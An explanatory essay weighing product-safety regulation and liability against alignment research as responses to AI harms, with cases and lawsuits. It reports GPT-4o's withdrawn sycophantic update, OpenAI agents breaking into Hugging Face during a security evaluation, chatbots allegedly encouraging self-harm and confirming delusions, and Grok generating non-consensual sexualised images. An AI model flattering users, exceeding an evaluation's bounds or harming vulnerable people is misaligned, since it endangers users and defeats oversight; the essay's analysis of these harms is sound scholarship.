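# Product-safety regulation or alignment research as the response to AI harms

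## What are the two responses, and which harms are they meant to answer?

Product-safety regulation and alignment research are two ways of dealing with harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Under regulation, a public authority sets rules that AI products must meet, and courts can hold companies liable for injuries their products cause. Alignment research tries to make the AI system itself do what the people who build or use it intend. The two often run side by side. But since the mid-2010s, critics have argued that concern about machines escaping human control, which motivates much alignment research, draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Others reply that a law cannot remove a fault engineers don't know how to fix, and that some dangers arise before a product is on sale.

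### The terms

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, and on checking that they do. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company pays raters to pick the better of two answers from the same chatbot, then trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes methods of checking such as red-teaming, in which testers play ill-intentioned users, and interpretability, the study of a model's intermediate computations as well as its answers. It also describes scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise a model whose knowledge exceeds its supervisor's. The field's main long-term concern is loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse.

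The word "alignment" has several meanings, three of which Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Some researchers call a model aligned when it does its task reliably, others when its use does not create or worsen bad social trends, and others when it does not steer the world towards outcomes people would not want. So two people who disagree about whether alignment research can help with biased hiring software may just be using the word differently. These aims can also conflict. In the paper's example, reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, means less misinformation today, but it also makes the model more competent, which a researcher worried about an AI takeover may object to unless extra safeguards are added. If alignment means doing what developers or users intend, a system that faithfully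 serves a harmful purpose still counts as aligned.

Product-safety regulation means public rules for products that apply before or after sale, such as requirements for testing, documentation, incident reporting and recall. In the European Union, for example, a carmaker cannot sell a new model until an authority has approved it, and must recall cars already on the road if a serious defect turns up.

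Product liability applies after an injury. It requires a maker or seller to compensate people hurt by a defective product. For example, if the handle of a new kettle snaps and boiling water scalds someone, that person can sue the manufacturer.

Corporate accountability is the broadest of these terms. It covers all legal means of making a company answer for its conduct, including liability suits, consumer-protection suits, audits and disclosure duties. For example, a state attorney general can sue a phone company over hidden charges even if no phone is broken and no customer is injured.

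Often one company, the developer, builds an AI model and another, the deployer, puts it to use. A bank that runs its customer service on another company's model is a deployer.

### Four kinds of harm

Present harms, the injuries and wrongs that AI systems in use have already caused, have quite different causes. Jha and colleagues distinguish dangers that come from incompetent systems from dangers that come from competent systems pointed the wrong way, and they treat malicious use as a further source of trouble. Dividing the cases by the place where things go wrong gives four kinds:

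- Unintended behaviour: the model acts in a way its developer did not want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of release because it had made the model flatter and agree with users to excess.
- Poor performance: the model is not good enough at its task. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shop's security video.
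- Harmful intended use: the model does what the deployer wants, and other people pay for it. Clearview AI copied billions of face photographs from the internet, without asking the people in them, so that police forces could search them; the Dutch data-protection authority fined the company 30.5 million euros in 2024.
- Misuse: a user turns the system against someone. In early 2024 fraudsters used deepfake video of senior colleagues to get an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about 25 million dollars.

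Alignment research applies most directly to unintended behaviour. Poor performance is largely a matter of ordinary engineering, or of not selling a system for jobs it cannot do (Jha and colleagues mention critics who think developers sometimes set a model a practically impossible task). When the intended use is harmful, aligning a system better with the deployer's wishes changes nothing or makes matters worse, for example by making a face-search engine more effective. Alignment research can partly address misuse, because developers can train a model to refuse fraudsters, but prosecutors can also go after the fraudsters.

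The line between unintended behaviour and intended use is not sharp. Suppose a company learns that its chatbot flatters people, finds that flattery keeps them talking, and leaves the behaviour in place. The flattery began as unintended behaviour but is now close to intended use, and how to class it depends on what the company knew and when. Jha and colleagues class predictive policing as a harm of incompetence because the models learned shallow or biased associations from their training data, but a police department might still be quite content with the output.

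Some complaints about AI do not fit any of the four, because they are mostly about how companies build the product rather than how it behaves. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power among the harms it wanted regulators to address. Safety testing a chatbot would not help a worker who developed post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's outputs, but labour law or other forms of corporate accountability might.

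### Three claims in one slogan

"Regulation rather than alignment research" can mean at least three things, and people who defend one often get credit or blame for all of them.

The effectiveness claim is that regulation reduces present harms more than alignment research does. Whether this is true is a hard empirical question. Useful evidence about regulation would compare injury rates before and after a rule took effect, or between places with and without it. For alignment research, it would compare the rate of some bad behaviour in a product people use, before and after a change in training. The answer probably differs between kinds of harm. A ban on scraping faces would apply to Clearview's photographs but not to GPT-4o's sycophancy, and the reverse is true of a training method that halves sycophancy.

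The priority claim is that regulation should get scarce money and political attention first. Someone could accept the effectiveness claim but reject this one because they think loss of control would be much worse than anything AI has done so far. Evidence for the priority claim has to cover how large and how likely each danger is, and what an extra million dollars or an extra month of a legislature's time would achieve. Expert rankings are one source. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which put such questions to 272 experts in repeated rounds. Its categories range from inequality and environmental harm to competitive races between developers. But a ranking of risks can't establish the priority claim alone, because available rules and research may be unable to do much about a grave risk.

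There is also the matter of whether the two responses compete for the same resources at all. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls this an open empirical question: attention to one set of AI problems might drain the other, or it might make people take the whole subject more seriously. (Häggström is a mathematician who says openly that his heart is mostly on the safety side.)

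The responsibility claim is that companies, not researchers, should bear the responsibility for harm. As DAIR put it, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Much of this is a moral judgement, but it also depends on who knew about the fault, who could have fixed it and who made money in the meantime. Internal emails and test records therefore matter more here than injury statistics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that proposals for accountability may help to reduce harm, but that their primary aim is justice for the people an AI system has hurt. So a company may owe an injured person compensation even if paying it prevents no future accident, and the responsibility claim could be right even if the effectiveness claim is wrong. Nor does the responsibility claim make alignment research pointless, since a company held responsible for its chatbot still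 needs someone who knows how to fix it.

### How the dispute developed

In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that fear of superhuman machines was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", above all discrimination. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, took her article as typical of a faction he called presentists. He called their opponents futurists. Many presentists distrusted speculation; Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Some futurists argued on ethical grounds that if every life counts equally, future lives count too, and since there may be vastly more of them, even a small chance of an AI catastrophe outweighs most present problems. Baum found it ironic that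 the same principle of equality underlies opposition to racial bias.

"Near-term" and "long-term" became the usual labels, and people began to object to them almost immediately. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the two sets of issues should not be treated as disconnected, because policies and research directions chosen now could shape the later outcome. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. For example, an algorithm that entrenches inequality for generations has long-term effects even if it is already in use. By 2024 Häggström wanted to drop the terminology, since many leading experts thought the supposedly long-term event might happen within the decade.

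The dispute reached the general public in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. DAIR replied within days that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way and fed the hype about "powerful digital minds". Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

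These documents are less opposed than the coverage suggested. The pause letter also called for new regulators, an auditing system and "liability for AI-caused harm". DAIR agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but also wanted compulsory disclosure of training data and a say for the people whom AI systems affect most. Even the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included a line on the need to address harms that people around the world already experience. In the spring of 2023 both sides wanted regulation but disagreed about its main purpose.

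Events since then have made the two kinds of harm even harder to separate. In 2025 families in the United States sued OpenAI and Character.AI, alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides. The suits concern injuries from products on sale, which are the critics' focus, but the claims depend on conversational behaviour of a kind that alignment researchers study. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, as the evaluation group METR reported that August. The break-in was a present harm of a type that people used to expect only in the distant future.

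### Why "ethics against safety" misdescribes the people involved

Commentators still tend to sort people into two camps: AI ethics, which is concerned with present harms and favours regulation, and AI safety, which is concerned with future catastrophe and favours alignment research. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) challenge these stereotypes in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, but they also find real differences. People near the safety stereotype generally think that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous agents nobody can control, while people near the ethics stereotype think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Much of the argument about money and urgency follows from this disagreement. The groups also differ in their values, with the safety group tending to prioritise the greatest number of people, including future generations,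 and the ethics group those who bear the heaviest burdens now.

But members of both groups don't trust technology companies to police themselves, blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for much of the trouble, and support many of the same policy proposals. Many people belong to neither group, and Bristow and colleagues mention security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and the "e/acc" movement, whose members want AI development to go faster. A person can also consistently take loss of control seriously and want strict liability for chatbot makers, and wouldn't fit into either camp alone.

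The terms "safety" and "misalignment" make things worse. Bristow and colleagues point out that if "safety" refers only to extinction, then biased policing is apparently not a safety matter for the people it affects. They also consider it a euphemism to call a biased decision about somebody's credit or criminal record a "misalignment". Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what "AI safety" ought to mean. They find that many researchers define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, while others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. They propose a much broader definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, whatever the harm, so studies of biased hiring software and of deceptive agents would belong to the same field. They think the definition matters in practice because it influences whose work gets funded and which experts politicians consult.

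Bristow and colleagues argue from published debate without counting researchers, and two later counts complicate their account. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one field. Yet 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had published on a mixture of safety and ethics topics. This second figure is generous because a single keyword from the other field was enough to classify an author as "mixed". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers, checked part of its work by hand, and found that 95.4 per cent did not engage with the other field in any depth. Only 32 papers attacked the other field outright. Ethics papers did so about four times as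 often as safety papers, which fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to step back come mostly from ethicists.

In the research literature, the AI ethics and AI safety fields mostly ignore each other and seldom attack each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that when both fields discuss AI governance, ethics papers mainly treat it as a way to assign liability and keep companies accountable, while safety papers mainly treat it as a way to keep the systems technically robust.

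## Why do critics want regulation rather than alignment research?

Critics of alignment research have five main reasons for preferring regulation. Some concern what the research can achieve, and others concern who does it and who decides its purpose. The complaint that long-term risks distract from present harms is separate and concerns attention and money. Few of these critics want the research to stop. They mostly think it deals with the wrong cause, or that the public should not have to rely on it.

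### Harm from business decisions

Critics argue that many AI harms follow from what a company chose to sell, to whom and with what precautions. Making the model behave better doesn't change those choices, so the company's next product may well do similar damage. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) hold a version of this view in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, where they call commercial activity a major source of risk once an AI system is in use. They criticize companies' own risk reports for dealing almost entirely with malicious users and leaving out profit-driven uses that may be just as harmful. One of their examples is chatbots that play a romantic partner. After families sued Character.AI, alleging that its bots were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, Meta relaxed its rules to let its own bots take part in explicit role-play.

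Accident investigators have come to similar conclusions about self-driving cars. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) re-examine the case of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. News reports concentrated on the software, which had not identified a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board also looked at the company and criticised its "inadequate safety culture". The operator had been distracted by a phone throughout the trip, and Uber's managers rarely checked on operators, although they had the means to do so.

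A defender of alignment research can reply that the software did fail, and that if the car had recognised the woman, the operator's phone would not have mattered. Technical faults and company carelessness often combine to cause an injury, and correcting either can prevent it. So the argument has to be tested case by case.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X, then part of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, let its users edit any photograph on the network with xAI's chatbot, Grok. People soon asked Grok to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or transparent underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly, often beneath the original picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked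 Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. In January X limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothes.

This history includes clear business decisions. xAI had offered a "spicy" setting for sexual images since August 2025, and it then added an editing tool to a social network full of photographs of people who had not consented to having them edited.

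But methods from alignment research could have prevented most of the injuries. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests and run a second model that checks each picture before anyone sees it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that a model cannot tell whether the person in a picture consented, so it can avoid making non-consensual intimate images only by refusing to make any intimate images. They think this restriction is worthwhile and add that many developers already impose it.

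xAI needed a reason to use methods that other companies were already using, rather than a research breakthrough, and a legal duty can supply that reason. Those methods may not work perfectly. In February 2026 Reuters reported that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised pictures of people after reporters had told it that the subjects did not consent. A company under a court order to prevent all such pictures would have to do much of that work with alignment methods, though xAI could also have removed the edit button from other people's photographs, which requires no research.

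### The Dutch childcare benefits

Alignment research would have been much less help in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay allowances worth tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and staff checked the ones with high scores. One input was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff got no information about why a family had scored so high. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

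With better technical work, the model's makers could have dropped nationality, compared error rates between groups and shown staff what had raised a score, and fewer innocent immigrant families would have come under suspicion. But families lost their savings because of how officials then treated them. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's allowance. One of its fraud teams also stopped payments to hundreds of a childminding agency's clients because it suspected the agency. And the model was already more or less aligned with the authority's wishes, since the authority wanted to find as many suspected fraudsters as it could.

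The critics are right that a better model would have left the main cause in place, but in this case public rules were part of that cause. The all-or-nothing rule was an interpretation of a statute, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. The data-protection authority declared the use of nationality unlawful in 2020 and fined the tax authority in 2021, years after the families had lost their money.

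### Who chooses the target

Alignment methods work equally well for a bad target, so better methods give more control to whoever chooses the target, whether a company or a government.

In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay republished by The Gradient, Dai asks whose values the companies have in mind. When she wrote it in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both trained their chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest. OpenAI used RLHF, and Anthropic used a variant in which another AI model did the rating. Dai thinks these aims are reasonable for a chatbot, but she objects that companies have settled for averaging people's judgements, which is much easier than dealing with their disagreements.

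The censorship objection takes this further. Ball and Hackemann (2026), who count themselves among alignment researchers, make it in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. They go through the stages at which a developer shapes a model and ask how a censor could use each of them:

- Filtering the training data costs the most and has the deepest effect, because a model cannot describe an event that is missing from everything it learned from, unless someone supplies the information later.
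- Training on preferences, as in RLHF, costs less. A developer can steer it by picking raters who share the desired opinions.
- A system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation, costs almost nothing. The developer can rewrite it at any time, though the change is superficial.

They have evidence for all three. Chinese companies remove text that contains banned keywords before training begins. China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. xAI apparently used the system prompt to bring Grok's answers closer to Musk's opinions. After one set of changes, which included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect",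 Grok praised Hitler. Some Western models also give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because state control has shaped so much of the Chinese text available for training.

Ball and Hackemann themselves discuss the reply that censors don't need alignment methods because a government can ban foreign models. Western chatbots are indeed unavailable in China. But people can see a ban, while they may never notice that a chatbot has left something out.

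A better reply is that regulation has the same weakness. The Chinese test questions are a product-safety rule under which the state defines a safe answer and the company has to show that its model gives one. Someone who distrusts whoever sets the target has as much reason to worry about a ministry as about a company, and probably more in a country with weak courts. Some legal systems also can't stop a company from slanting its own model. Ball and Hackemann note that in the United States the First Amendment might even protect this. They want independent audits of companies' alignment practices, standard tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that nobody depends on one. They oppose stopping alignment research because models without safeguards would help criminals and endanger people in crisis.

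### Safety of a system in its setting

Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to write an email telling an office worker that a project deadline has moved and asking her to click a link. The text is harmless, but the link leads to a harmful web page that the chatbot is never shown. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model could refuse to write this email only by refusing to write ordinary office emails too. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, safety depends on the setting in which people use a model rather than on the model itself. Most defences should therefore be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. A company can also review an account's hundreds of requests for patterns that no single request would reveal.

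They limit the claim in ways that people who quote the title tend to forget. It is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and reward hacking (when a model scores well on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure). They also accept that developers should train models to refuse some requests in any setting, especially requests for sexual images of children.

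Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from safety engineering, the discipline applied to aircraft and nuclear plants. Safety engineers distinguish what a system is for from the harm it might do in the process. A delivery robot that carries parcels quickly is doing what its owner wants, but a safety engineer asks whom it could run over. Khlaaf treats alignment as one of the owner's requirements for the product. A system can meet all its requirements and still injure people, so a developer who offers alignment as proof of safety has skipped the risk assessment. That assessment also requires a description of the product's operating conditions, which nobody has written for a general-purpose chatbot.

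Two real failures support this view. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida because the system did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden it at any moment. According to Raji and Dobbe, investigators blamed both his over-reliance on the automation and the car's way of checking his attention, which was to monitor his handling of the steering wheel. At a Texas cancer hospital, the problem was the data. The hospital invested 62 million dollars over five years in an adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept the system from using patient records, so it learned from medical guidelines and journal articles instead. The programme closed before any physician had trusted the system with a real patient.

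AI developers have started to borrow terms from safety engineering, and some safety engineers object to how they use them. A "safety case" is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that the safety cases frontier AI researchers have proposed depart from many of the field's basic methods, and that this limits how effective they can be.

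*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts some of their points but not the general rule. Some measures work best in the model, others in the product or the place where people use it, and choosing between them takes judgement. There are good reasons to put at least some of the effort into the model, since thousands of businesses may build on the same one and a fault in it reaches all their customers. Strauss and colleagues warn that many of the protections in a company's own chatbot may be missing when another business connects to the underlying model, and that hardly any published research shows how often those businesses add their own. A safer model gives businesses that neglect to add protections a better starting point.

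The email example is also dated. In 2024 a chatbot typically answered one request at a time. An agent that builds the fake web page as well as the email has access to the harmful part and could refuse, although a careful criminal can still divide the job between several models.

### Companies as guardians

People are more likely to blame an AI company if the danger is described as a product it decided to sell than if it is described as a rogue machine, which the engineers who build such machines seem best qualified to handle. In *What is 'AI alignment'?*, the AI accountability researcher Snoswell (2023) objects that talk of alignment presents AI companies as "guardians protecting users from rogue AI", when they develop the systems that may do the harm. He adds that treating safety as a technical problem puts power in the wrong place, and argues that public debate and democratic institutions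 should decide which risks count.

Dai suspects that much of what companies call alignment is "product development in disguise". Market researchers were asking focus groups which version of a product they preferred long before anyone did this with chatbots. She argues that training on preferences produces a chatbot that sounds good, which helps it sell, but leaves the underlying model largely unchanged. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Both named her Mei and described her as shy, studious and diligent. This was one question to two chatbots in 2023, so it cannot measure anything, but it is a fair example of a polite model that still stereotypes.

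A method can work even if companies have a commercial motive for promoting it, though. Carmakers advertise their crash-test results because safety sells, and the cars still protect people. The motive is a reason for outsiders to check the companies' claims. Alignment research also extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Dai says that many people who fear human extinction from AI dislike those companies' focus on products as much as she does, and that she isn't asking anyone to give up the research. Snoswell also allows that the research may be useful and directs his criticism at the framing. Their argument is most convincing as a case against letting a company judge the safety of its own product.

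### What safety researchers have studied

Snoswell also claims that alignment research tends to concern hypothetical future systems. Two surveys published in 2025 are relevant to this claim, but their findings seem at first to conflict.

Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words that point to high-risk uses and effects, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "sycophancy". About 4 per cent of the companies' generative-AI papers and 6 per cent of the universities' dealt with any of these uses or effects.

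The counts for single topics are very small. (The survey divided the credit for joint papers, so these are adjusted figures.)

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 |

Corporate safety work was mostly about aligning and testing models before release. Only four papers in the whole collection examined moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

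The 4 per cent figure looks worse than it is because it is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, and only about 16 per cent of those papers were about safety. A keyword search also misses papers that describe the same problem in other words, and published papers are weak evidence of what a company fixes internally.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a different sample. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work and traced citations from 11 influential papers. After reading, they kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them by the risk each one addressed. The largest of the eight groups covered problems with noise and outliers, such as a classifier making mistakes when a picture is slightly corrupted. The second largest covered a lack of monitoring, including research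 on understanding "black box" models, and the third covered systems built to the wrong specification. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, included the papers that discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety has largely been a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and that its association with human extinction is misleading.

Both surveys can be right, because they count different things. A method for training a classifier on badly labelled data counts as work on a concrete present problem in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's sense. But it doesn't measure what happens to patients after a hospital buys the classifier, which is what Strauss and colleagues are looking for. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one narrow field of application, so many studies of a single medical chatbot, for example, would not have qualified.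 They also left out most of what AI companies and online forums publish, where much of the work on loss of control appears.

Snoswell's claim is therefore too broad if he means safety research as a whole, since plenty of it concerns existing kinds of system. The complaint that researchers rarely study products in use has much better support. It is unclear how far this is still true, because the later of the two samples ends in March 2025, before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o and before most of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

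### Research that binds nobody

A company decides whether to do safety research and whether to publish it, and it can ignore the results even when the research is excellent. As long as the work is voluntary, a competitor that skips it breaks no rule, and only a public rule can oblige every company at once.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make this argument for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They write about military AI, but their general complaint is that AI companies have taken over the decision about how much risk is acceptable, which should belong to the public. They compare AI with nuclear power, where Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed early methods for estimating the risks of plants. He proposed as an upper limit the level of risk that people accept in everyday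 life, about 100 deaths a year for every million people. He thought the technologist's job ended with the estimate, and that in a democracy others would decide how much risk to accept.

Engineers still work with numerical limits on failure. At the strictest of four standard levels, a safety function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it has to act. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with proposed safety claims for AI, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which include no number and no definition of catastrophe. They call the practice "safety revisionism" because familiar terms such as "safety case" suggest that a product meets an established standard when it doesn't.

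Companies may also have reasons not to look for problems. Strauss and colleagues note that the firms with the fullest data on harm have the least incentive to study it publicly, because detailed logs could become evidence in a lawsuit. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar disincentive to test for misuse. A developer that discovers how useful its model is to hackers, and can't prevent that use, must either hold the model back or admit that it released the model knowing the risk.

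The critics are surely right that voluntary research can't replace a rule. The Grok case shows how little voluntary work helps when one company decides not to do it. Such work has still produced results. Strauss and colleagues themselves credit Anthropic with research on sycophancy and reward hacking, and Narayanan and Kapoor say many developers blocked nude images without waiting for a scandal.

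Deciding what the rule should require is harder. An engineer can give a failure rate for a valve after testing many identical valves under known conditions. Khlaaf warned in a 2023 paper that techniques for random hardware failures don't suit AI, whose failures come from its design, and that nobody can properly assess a general-purpose model without defined conditions of use. Regulators could insist on such conditions and allow chatbots only for listed purposes, which would change the product a great deal. Or they could limit the behaviour itself. A legislature might forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm in more than one conversation in a million, but someone would still have to work out how to measure and reduce that rate.

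## How does product liability apply to a harmful chatbot?

A court can hold a chatbot's maker liable even if no legislature has set a safety limit for chatbots. Under product liability, an injured person sues, and a judge or jury decides whether the product was safe enough. In the United States, someone who sues under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, generally has to show that the chatbot is a product, that it has a defect and that the defect caused the injury. The company can contest each point, and it can also argue that the claim is barred by the First Amendment, which protects free speech, or by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post on them.

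### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer, aged 14, began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, in April 2023. According to her complaint, he became addicted within months and fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the character.

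Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, offered to help with a farewell note and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the conversations continued. OpenAI answered that Adam had been at risk for years, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

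California's courts then grouped the Raine case with others under the number JCCP 5431. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the eight cases in the original motion, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By February 2026 the group contained twelve cases. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) highlights the claimants' complaint of "sycophantic design", that OpenAI built ChatGPT to please its users and so confirmed the delusions and suicidal thoughts of vulnerable people. Coordination puts separate lawsuits before one judge to save work, and doesn't mean the court thinks the claims are sound.

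More suits have followed, and they concern several kinds of injury:

- Murder and suicide: Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Lawyers for the two estates brought separate suits, which allege that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him.
- Medical advice: one family alleges that ChatGPT coached a student to mix two drugs without telling him that the mixture would probably kill him, as Field (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Gave Student Fatal Drug Advice, Parents Say*. Another suit, which Field (2026) describes in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, blames the chatbot for a schedule on which a woman reduced her anti-seizure medicine.
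- Psychosis: two of the three suits in IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) come from people who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. The third concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15.
- Violence against strangers: victims' families and survivors of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died, allege that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman plan it.

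### Product or service

Strict product liability developed around physical goods such as cars, water heaters and chairs, and courts have mostly refused to extend it to ideas and words. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected a product claim by two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. But the same court accepted that an aeronautical chart can be a product, because a pilot uses it as a tool, much like a compass. A chatbot has something in common with both the encyclopedia and the chart.

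In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that it is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app". She separated the complaint's claims about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from its claims about design. The design claims were that the app did not confirm users' ages, that it offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and that its characters had human mannerisms such as stammering. Conway relied on an earlier Florida case in which a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app had distracted him. The trial court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app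 itself and not any idea it conveyed.

Later summaries of this ruling contradict one another. The legal news service Mealey's, in *Judge* (2025), reported that a chatbot "constitutes a product under Florida law", while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. Conway answered it, but only for the claims about design. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, at which a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim, so she did not decide whether the app was defective. The parties settled before any court decided that, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

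OpenAI continues to dispute that ChatGPT is a product. In the California cases it has called ChatGPT a "software based service". In October 2026 it argued in three suits over the Florida State University shooting that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their complaints, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

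A company that provides a service can still be liable for negligence, that is, for failing to take reasonable care. The National Law Review's view that accepting OpenAI's description would decide the California cases therefore seems too strong. Conway let Garcia's negligence claim go ahead because Character Technologies had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was in a position to control it. She relied partly on the allegation that the defendants knew of the danger, since Google employees had warned, before the founders left to start the company, that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. A claimant who loses on the product question therefore loses the easier route and has to prove both that the chatbot was dangerous and that the company behaved unreasonably.

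### When is the design defective?

The suits allege design defects, which every copy of a product shares, rather than a fault in the particular copy of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used. US courts use two main tests for design defects, and states differ on which test applies.

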